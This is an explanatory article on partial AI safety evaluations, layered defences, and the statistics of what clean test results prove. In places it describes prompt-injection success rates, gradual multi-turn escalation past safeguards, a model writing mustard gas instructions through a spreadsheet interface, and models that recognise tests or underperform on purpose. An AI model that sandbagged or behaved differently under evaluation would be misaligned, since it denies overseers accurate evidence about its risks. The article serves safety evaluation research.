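# Partial safety evaluations and defence in depth for AI risk

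## What are partial safety tests and layered defences?

A partial safety evaluation tests an AI system for one capability, behaviour or route to harm and leaves others untested. Most safety tests of AI models are partial. Developers run them alongside safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. Every safeguard in use today fails some of the time, so developers tend to use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth.

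Before releasing a new language model, a hypothetical developer spends a few weeks testing whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Biologists question the model, grade its answers, and conclude that it offers little more help than a search engine. The model passes, but nobody has checked whether it can break into computer networks or whether it deceives its users.

A reassuring result from a biology test has some value because it makes one feared route to mass casualties look less likely. It gives almost no evidence about network attacks. Even for biology, its value depends on how good the test was and whether anyone will act differently because of the result.

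### Tests and safeguards

A test produces information, while a safeguard blocks or limits harm. Testing the model in the example does not reduce the risk unless someone acts on the result, such as by delaying the release, adding a filter, restricting who may use the model, or securing the computers that hold it.

Some developers write that link down in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 independent experts, calls these rules "if-then commitments". For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer brings in stronger security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards of this kind because their tests had failed to rule out that the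 models could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the companies' rules, that was enough to require the safeguards, even though the tests had not shown that the models could give such help. The tests would not have reduced the risk if the companies had planned the same release whatever the result.

Tests and safeguards can overlap. An input filter, for example, is a safeguard that tests every message and blocks those that fail. In practice, a safeguard differs from a test alone because it acts on the result without waiting for someone to decide.

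Evaluations also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave. When researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The original and warm versions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, so measuring only capability would have missed the change.

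A safeguard evaluation measures how well a protection holds when someone attacks it. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs that circumvent its safeguards. For major models released up to the middle of 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. The success rate depends heavily on how many tries attackers get. If each try had the same independent chance of success, succeeding half the time in ten tries would mean succeeding only about 7% of the time in one, and a developer could quote either number.

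### Pathways, threat models and coverage

A pathway is one sequence of events by which an AI system could lead to a given harm. In one biological pathway, an amateur asks a model for help, obtains materials, succeeds in a laboratory and releases the product. In another, a trained virologist already knows most of this and needs help with a single difficult step. The hypothetical test above dealt with the amateur, so a model could pass it and still be useful to the virologist.

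Evaluators start from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which pathways and with what resources. Two developers who both report that they "tested for biological risk" may have tested different things if one had an untrained individual in mind and the other a well-funded group.

Coverage is the share of the total risk that lies on the pathways a test or safeguard addresses:

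coverage = risk on the pathways addressed ÷ risk on all pathways

Risk here means expected harm, the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the hypothetical model carries 100 units of risk: 25 from biology, 45 from cyberattacks and 30 from deception. A test of all biological pathways would have 25% coverage. If the amateur accounts for 15 of the 25 biological units, the test the developer ran has 15% coverage, and even a flawless result would leave 85 units unexamined. Counting topics would be misleading, because it would suggest that testing one of the three covers a third of the risk.

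Nobody knows what fraction of the pathways the tests cover, because the total includes pathways that no one has thought of yet. Any statement about coverage is therefore a judgement, and it may be a poor one. The pathways also interact. A model that deceives its evaluators could hide what it knows about biology, so leaving deception untested also makes the biological test less reliable.

Developers differ in which risks they plan to test for. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a frontier AI safety framework, which describes how the company will test for and respond to severe risks. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. However, in the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement but not persuasion or unlawful discrimination, while Nvidia's does the reverse.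 A model that satisfied either framework would have been only partially evaluated, with different gaps in each case.

### Defence in depth: from trenches to reactors

The idea of layering imperfect protections is much older than AI. Wellock (2016), a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War. Both stopped relying on a single front line and built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who took the first trench would face another behind it. The metaphor passed to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, where it suited the people responsible for the safety of the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

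By 1957, defence in depth was being used to argue that nuclear reactors were safe. In a study of major reactor accidents, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The NRC (2016) treats that statement as central to six decades of practice, but *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people had not always used or defined the term consistently.

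The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, describes defence in depth more precisely. Its *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails.

| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
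| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions, stop the accident progressing and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

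Early reactor designers worked with roughly the first three levels. The industry added the last two after operating experience and studies of severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, led engineers to accept that the first three would sometimes fail. The fourth level manages accidents more severe than the plant was designed to handle, and the fifth protects people outside the plant. Prevention still has priority, on the grounds that a plant behaves more predictably before something goes wrong than after.

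The IAEA attaches two conditions to defence in depth that are easy to overlook when applying the idea in other fields. First, the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. A fire or an earthquake can cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it at the same time, so designers physically separate redundant safety systems. Where independence is impossible, as with the sudden failure of the vessel that holds the reactor core, designers have to compensate with better materials, inspections and wider safety margins. Second, having several elements of defence in place does not justify running the plant without another, so an operator cannot use an excellent emergency plan as a reason to run without a protection system.

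Independence between layers has been hard to achieve even in the nuclear industry, which has worked at it for decades. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) concludes that defence in depth remains valid but that plants need more independence between levels, more redundancy and more diversity. It also warns that small modular reactors on one site may share a control room or a fuel pool, so they could fail together.

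Nuclear engineers also attach numbers to the result. In the 1996 text, future plants were expected to have a probability of severe core damage below 1 in 100,000 per year of operation, and a probability of a major release at least ten times lower. Much smaller values would be difficult to validate, according to the text. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers' frameworks, by contrast, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

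### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered defence comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. He compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. The holes differ from slice to slice, and they open, close and move over time. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard through.

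Reason meant the Swiss cheese model to help explain accidents as much as to help prevent them. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts a "person approach", which looks for the nurse or surgeon who made the mistake, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions they were working in. The model belongs to the system approach. Some holes in the cheese are slips by people on the spot, and others have been there for months, such as two drugs in similar packaging on the same pharmacy shelf. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), the model took about ten years to reach its familiar form, with direct influence from John Wreathall. It has had critics in safety research.

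The picture of separate slices can mislead, and so can anything built on it, because it suggests that each layer fails for a separate reason. In hospitals, several layers often fail for the same reason. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. When staff are hurried, a technologist may mislabel an X-ray, the surgeon may not notice, and the last check, marking the site on the patient's skin, may be rushed or skipped.

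### The layers around an AI model

The 2025 update draws the AI version of the Swiss cheese model with four slices: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's resilience. The training slice covers work on both the data and the model, and separating the two gives five layers. The layers are easiest to understand by following the amateur from the opening example through them.

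The first layer of defence is data filtering. Before training, developers remove material that would teach the model something dangerous, such as certain virology papers, so that an amateur can learn less from the model. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering is also difficult because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and the same paper can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to cause harm.

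Developers then train the model to behave well. People rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In adversarial training, developers also write attacks on their own model and teach it to refuse them. The model then refuses amateurs who ask outright for harmful help. But developers can only train against failures they have examples of, and attackers keep finding new ones.

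Input and output filters are separate programs that screen what goes into the finished model and what comes out. They can catch a dangerous answer even when the model does not refuse to give it. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks on them are known. The amateur may still get through by splitting the project into small questions that each look innocent.

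Monitoring after release is meant to catch what the filters miss. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and close the account. Monitoring also includes tools such as watermarks, which are hidden marks that help investigators trace the source of AI-generated text or images. A determined user can often remove these marks.

The last layer is society's ability to respond, which is mostly outside the developer's control. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Disease surveillance can spot an outbreak early, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics can limit it. Like the fifth nuclear level, much of this layer is meant for when every earlier layer has failed. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

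Not every model has all five layers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model and run it without the company's filters or monitoring. Users can also train away its refusals, and the company cannot recall it. The only remaining layers are data filtering, to the extent that it worked, and whatever society can do. Layering mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse. It may do less about diffuse effects such as job losses, where there is no single event to stop.

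### The dispute

Partial safety measures can protect better in combination than alone. Bengio and colleagues call all current techniques for managing AI risk flawed, but hold that layering them can give much stronger protection. The 2026 report compares these techniques with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection but which together substantially reduce the risk. Partial tests are also useful because no testing before release can anticipate every way a model might fail. A narrow test may find a fixable problem that a developer would miss by waiting for a complete test, which will never arrive.

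Sceptics reply that layered defences provide less protection than they appear to. They cite the hospital case to argue that protections with a common weakness fail together, so counting them as separate exaggerates the safety they provide. AI safeguards may have the same problem, since even models from different developers can share vulnerabilities. Sceptics also worry that people can easily shorten "passed a test for biological weapons help" to "passed safety testing", and that a manager who hears the short version may spend less on the risks that nobody examined. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, may find nothing because it had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof of low risk.

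Both sides can accept the same figures for how often each safeguard fails on its own. They disagree about how often the safeguards fail together and about what people do once they feel safer. Adding a filter protects the hypothetical developer against whatever the filter stops, but the developer may still end up with more risk than it started with if it then decides to postpone the cyber test.

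## How much should a clean result on one narrow test reassure us?

Suppose the hypothetical developer asks its model 300 dangerous biology questions and gets 300 harmless answers. That should make anyone less worried, but how much less depends on how worried they were to begin with and how often a dangerous model would give a harmful answer. The result is strong evidence that this model is not dangerous if a dangerous one would answer one question in a hundred harmfully, but almost no evidence if it would do so only once in a million.

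The arithmetic is easiest to follow for an ideal test of one harm rate, meaning the share of trials in which the model does the harmful thing. In an ideal test, every trial has the same chance of failure, no trial affects another, and the graders never miss a harmful answer. The model also behaves as it would in real use, but a model that can recognise a test may not do so, however many trials it faces. Finally, the questions resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states this condition strictly, requiring testers to draw each case with the same probability as it has of arising in operation. AI tests rarely meet all of these conditions, so a developer usually learns less from a real set of 300 questions than from an ideal one.

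### From prior odds to posterior odds

A developer who sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous holds prior odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. After the test, it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

By Bayes' theorem for two competing hypotheses, a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the developer's estimate of the odds of danger unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides those odds by ten.

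Now suppose that a dangerous model fails each trial with probability p and that a safe model never fails. The dangerous model gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The safe model always gets through, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is (1 − p)^n divided by 1:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds × (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, 50 clean trials multiply the odds of danger by 0.605, reducing them from 0.111 to 0.067, a probability of about 6.3%. After 300 clean trials, the multiplier is 0.049 and the probability is about 0.5%. A test of 300 trials has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it would detect a dangerous model of this kind 95% of the time. The table shows the probability of danger after a clean result, starting from 10% each time.

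| Clean trials | Dangerous model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| 3,000 | below 0.001% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.5% |

If a harm appears once in a million trials, it takes about 3 million clean trials to cut the odds that it is present by a factor of 20. A clean result on 300 questions, which is nearly conclusive for a harm that appears in 1% of trials, barely changes those odds.

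A model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries will produce one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Test sets are far smaller than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

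### The rule of three

Without stating a prior, we can find the highest harm rate consistent with a clean result. We count a rate p as consistent if a model with that rate would get through n independent trials without causing harm at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

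The rule of three in statistics says that after n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. That is 1% for 300 trials and one in a million for 3 million. These bounds match the twentyfold reductions in the table because 95% confidence leaves 5%, which is one twentieth.

Under the rule, if a model's harm rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would come back clean. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on the prior. After 300 clean trials, a developer who started with a 10% probability that the rate was above 1% ends at 0.5%, but one who started at 90% ends at 31%.

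Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. It also warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because people may mistake 3/n, an upper limit, for an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Thoroughness matters in AI tests too. If the graders miss half of all harmful answers, 300 clean trials put the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 2% instead of 1%.

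The n in the rule must also be the number of trials for the harm in question, which can be much smaller than the size of the test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark of 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk. If a model passed every prompt, the rule would give an upper limit of about one in 1,900 on its overall rate of harmful answers. But the average category has only 18 prompts, and a model that gave harmful answers 15% of the time in one category would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 18.

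Makers of self-driving cars had the same problem with road tests. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), most companies whose cars are even close to the safety target will observe no fatal failures, so a clean record does little to separate good cars from slightly worse ones. To show by the rule of three that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without one. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) appeared. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that fatal crashes happen less than about once per 7 million miles.

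Reliability engineers call such targets "ultra-high reliability", meaning that failure-free testing alone could not feasibly show that they have been met. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) still treats this as a core challenge for self-driving cars. It also holds that when to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept.

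### Kaur's evidential ceiling

The calculation so far assumed that a safe model never fails. All real models sometimes fail, so a more realistic test compares a model with an unacceptable harm rate to one with a lower, acceptable rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through this case to find which harms developers can rule out with a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, who works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. Recalculation confirms its formulas and tabulated figures, but not some of its descriptions of those figures.

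Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk within a fixed testing budget. The exculpatory ceiling is the largest possible shift towards acceptable risk, and the incriminating ceiling is the largest possible shift towards elevated risk. A clean result is the best a model can do on a benchmark, so it shifts the odds by the exculpatory ceiling. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers cannot raise that ceiling, because processing the answers adds no information about the model that produced them.

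To calculate the ceiling, let p be the harm rate of the dangerous model and rp the rate of the acceptable one, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim to have halved a harm. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is then:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n

When r is zero, this becomes (1 − p)^n again. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model fails on one in a thousand such prompts and an acceptable model on one in two thousand, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.77. A developer who started with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous would end at 7.9%.

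Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to shrink the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)]

At r = 0.5 this is twice as many trials as when a safe model never fails. Kaur's figures for that case are:

| Reduction in the odds of danger | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
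| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is dangerous must fall before release depends on the prior odds and on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one needs a hundredfold reduction.

The same formula also gives the rarest harm that a benchmark of at most N trials can address:

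p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. Under those assumptions, no feasible benchmark is large enough for harms with a rate below about 1 in 72,000. For these rarer harms, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk falls below that rate, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

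The boundary in Kaur's "impossibility" theorem depends on the reduction required and the number of trials allowed. Requiring a tenfold reduction instead of a halving moves it to about 1 in 22,000. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets. Angell and colleagues generated more than 3 million answers from each of five small models, but they used only 313 requests, with 10,000 answers to each. A developer with enough computing power may find it easier to produce a million answers than to write 100,000 questions that differ in ways that matter.

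### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

Kaur also finds that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is:

(1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The failure counts against the model, because a dangerous model is 1/r times as likely as a safe one to fail on any given trial. The other n − 1 trials were clean and count in its favour. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the one failure and the 519 clean trials carry equal weight when p is about 0.13%, and the clean trials outweigh the failure only if p is higher.

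Kaur reports that, at a harm rate of 1%, a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one, measured on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is easy to misread, because one failure is also evidence of acceptable risk. In 520 trials, the dangerous model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better.

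When p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and only then, one failure counts against the model but by less than a clean result counts in its favour. At 0.2%, for example, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by about 40%, while one failure raises them by about 19%.

All of this holds only if acceptable models sometimes fail too. If they never did, one genuine failure would prove a model dangerous, and no number of clean trials could outweigh it. Kaur also refers to a "reproduced failure" when describing the comparison in the abstract, but the formula covers a harmful answer seen only once.

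Reproducing a failure mainly helps to show whether the model is capable of the harm at all, which Kaur treats as a separate question. If the procedure for confirming a failure gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds of capability by 100, while a test with no failures barely changes them when the harm is rare. A developer that can repeatedly get the model to produce instructions for a weapon therefore gains nothing by pointing to the 519 prompts that the model handled safely.

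### The audit of eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight evaluation suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a subset of SafetyBench (2,100). A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing a suite cleanly if the suite has at least 299 prompts. All of the suites except XSTest are that large.

For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites in the audit has. A model with that harm rate would pass StrongREJECT cleanly 73% of the time, AdvBench 59% of the time, and the 2,100 questions from SafetyBench, the largest suite, 12% of the time. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 trials, the standard takes about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has.

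A developer with a typical suite can more easily show that a model's harm rate is probably below 1% than show that the model is safer than its predecessor. If the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5% between models, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's audit took only the number of prompts from each suite and applied the same assumed harm rates to all eight. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, so a perfect score there would not show whether the model gives dangerous answers. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is best read as a calculation of what ideal tests of these sizes could establish.

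Developers could make such calculations easier by publishing their counts. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials. That result, in Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which puts the rate between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts. Even there the number of trials is ambiguous, because Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Users receive individual answers, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer from the published figures.

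### Fewer trials than the count suggests

In one of the four Claude 2 cases, about half of the sampled answers went wrong. Neither five answers to one prompt nor five versions of the same question are five independent trials. Benchmark authors often write prompts from templates and paraphrases, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

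effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the developer's 300 biology questions come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about 88 independent questions. A clean sheet would then take the developer from 10% to 4.4%, instead of to 0.5%. Kaur warns that using the effective number in this way is an approximation, but positive correlation always makes a clean sheet weaker evidence.

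Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much shared material between questions matters on real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a score, about three times as large, so DROP gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%, so evaluators have to measure the overlap in each case. Miller studied average scores on tests of ability, but shared material could matter just as much in tests for rare harms, where a whole family of prompts may miss the one wording that produces the harm.

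Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study software that has to act only when something goes wrong, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. They describe each trial by two numbers, the probability of failure on demand (p, the chance that the system fails when needed) and the probability that one failure follows another. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. In the extreme case, where the trials are completely dependent, the first result determines all the rest, so the chance is 1 − p however many trials there are.

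With p at 1%, 300 completely dependent trials would lower the developer's 10% only to 9.9%. They would lower it to 2.4% in a case halfway between, where each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". They propose that assessors state how much they doubt the assumption and then adopt the most pessimistic conclusion those beliefs allow.

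Overlap is less of a problem for evaluators who only want to rank models. Spagliardi and colleagues closely reproduced the ranking from a full safety benchmark with at least 80% fewer prompts, wherever their standard of agreement could be met. On AIR-Bench they needed as little as 0.1% of the prompts, or about six. But six clean answers are compatible with a harm rate of up to 39%. A developer that trims its tests to save money on rankings should not use the trimmed version to rule out a rare harm.

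### Finding harms too rare to wait for

A test that asks each question only once will often miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. When Angell and colleagues put the 313 StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully on a single try. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be grading errors, because an automated grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests over that many tries. Even so, a single refusal doesn't show that the model will always refuse that request.

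We can learn more from each trial by using people or programs that are good at finding failures. Kaur extends the formula to red teams by replacing the harm rates with the red team's success rates against dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand.

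If the same red team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore makes a failure informative only if the red team often fails against acceptable ones. (Kaur writes in the caption for these examples that two of them differ by "two orders of magnitude", but the table lists 3.17 and 2.92 bits of evidence, which are nearly equal.) A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, because the attackers learn from one attempt to the next. To find out whether the 90% is realistic, a developer has to test the red team on a model it knows to be dangerous, and few developers publish the resulting success rate.

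Researchers can also use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. If the copy produces a harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original would, each sighting counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With this method, Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

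Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model to make the events more likely. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of adjusting the weights. Those events were the appearance of particular words or word fragments, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy for real harms in frontier models is unknown.

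Kaur says that the boundary would move if someone showed that adaptive methods need fewer trials for rare harms than the formula implies. Importance sampling comes close, but only for a fixed prompt and a harm that the researchers have defined in advance, so it cannot find dangerous prompts that nobody thought to try. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

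Jones and colleagues deal with part of that gap by forecasting. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts, and extend the trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that real users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and its forecasts can change depending on which prompts are tested.

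In the developer's biology test, asking 300 varied questions once each can detect a model that gives harmful answers to about one question in a hundred. A few thousand questions could detect a rate of one in a thousand. Even that many could not rule out a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries, which a user who asked 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting. If a single such answer could do serious damage, the developer also needs evidence from skilled attackers or rare-event methods, and safeguards that work when the model fails.

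## What can a narrow test miss?

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a dangerous model would fail the test if the developer asked enough questions. Some dangerous models would pass no matter how many questions the developer asked, because the test does not cover whatever makes them dangerous. This limits how reassuring a clean result can be, even after many trials.

### The coverage limit

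Let s be the share of dangerous models that would pass the test however many trials the developer ran. The remaining dangerous models fail each trial with probability p, as before. The chance that a dangerous model gets through n trials cleanly is then:

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n

If a safe model always passes, this is also the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is, which gives a floor:

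lowest possible odds of danger = prior odds × s

If the developer again starts from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and half of all dangerous models would pass regardless, the odds cannot fall below 1 to 18, or a probability of about 5.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of s, with p at 1%.

| Share of dangerous models that always pass (s) | Probability of danger after 300 clean trials | After unlimited clean trials |
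|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With s at 0.5, increasing the number of questions from 300 to infinity would lower the probability from 5.5% by about a fifth of a percentage point. Keeping to 300 questions but choosing them so that s falls to 0.2 would lower it to 2.6%. After a few hundred trials, a developer worried about a harm of this frequency should usually spend its money on a different kind of test.

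The developer cannot tell from its results what s, the chance that a dangerous model passes, is, because a pass looks the same whether s is 0 or 0.9. It has to judge s from the ways a dangerous model could pass. There are at least six: the danger lies on a pathway nobody tested, the test task differs from the real one, the evaluators fail to draw out what the model can do, the model recognises the test, it underperforms on purpose, or someone changes it after the test. If each of these let one dangerous model in ten pass, independently of the others, s would be 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, even though no single part of the test was bad. It would be lower if they tended to let the same models pass.

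### Untested pathways

Anthropic found a pathway of this kind when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer's graphical interface instead of in a text conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the model wrote detailed instructions for making the gas in a spreadsheet and also kept accounts for a criminal gang. Such misuse was absent or much rarer when the company tested the model in text alone. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results on the graphical interface, so the weakness was not new. A text test has an s of 1 for a model that misbehaves only when it operates a spreadsheet, so even a million text prompts would not have found the problem.

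A narrow test can easily leave out long conversations too. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations that Anthropic published on 13 November, argues that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of its examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and the intention to target vulnerable people only becomes visible across the whole conversation.

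Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The conversation can then go differently each time, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This should catch many models that would pass a list of single prompts. It still depends on the simulated user trying the approaches that real users will try. The post also offers recommendations from experience, so a developer can't learn from it how much smaller s becomes.

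Making tests safer can also make them narrower. Ryan reports that after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That was probably sensible, but during such a pause the company learns less about what its models do online.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that evaluators can only test for dangers they have imagined, and that a model may have very different abilities from a human expert. They give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might notice a biological threat that biologists had missed and so left out of their threat models.

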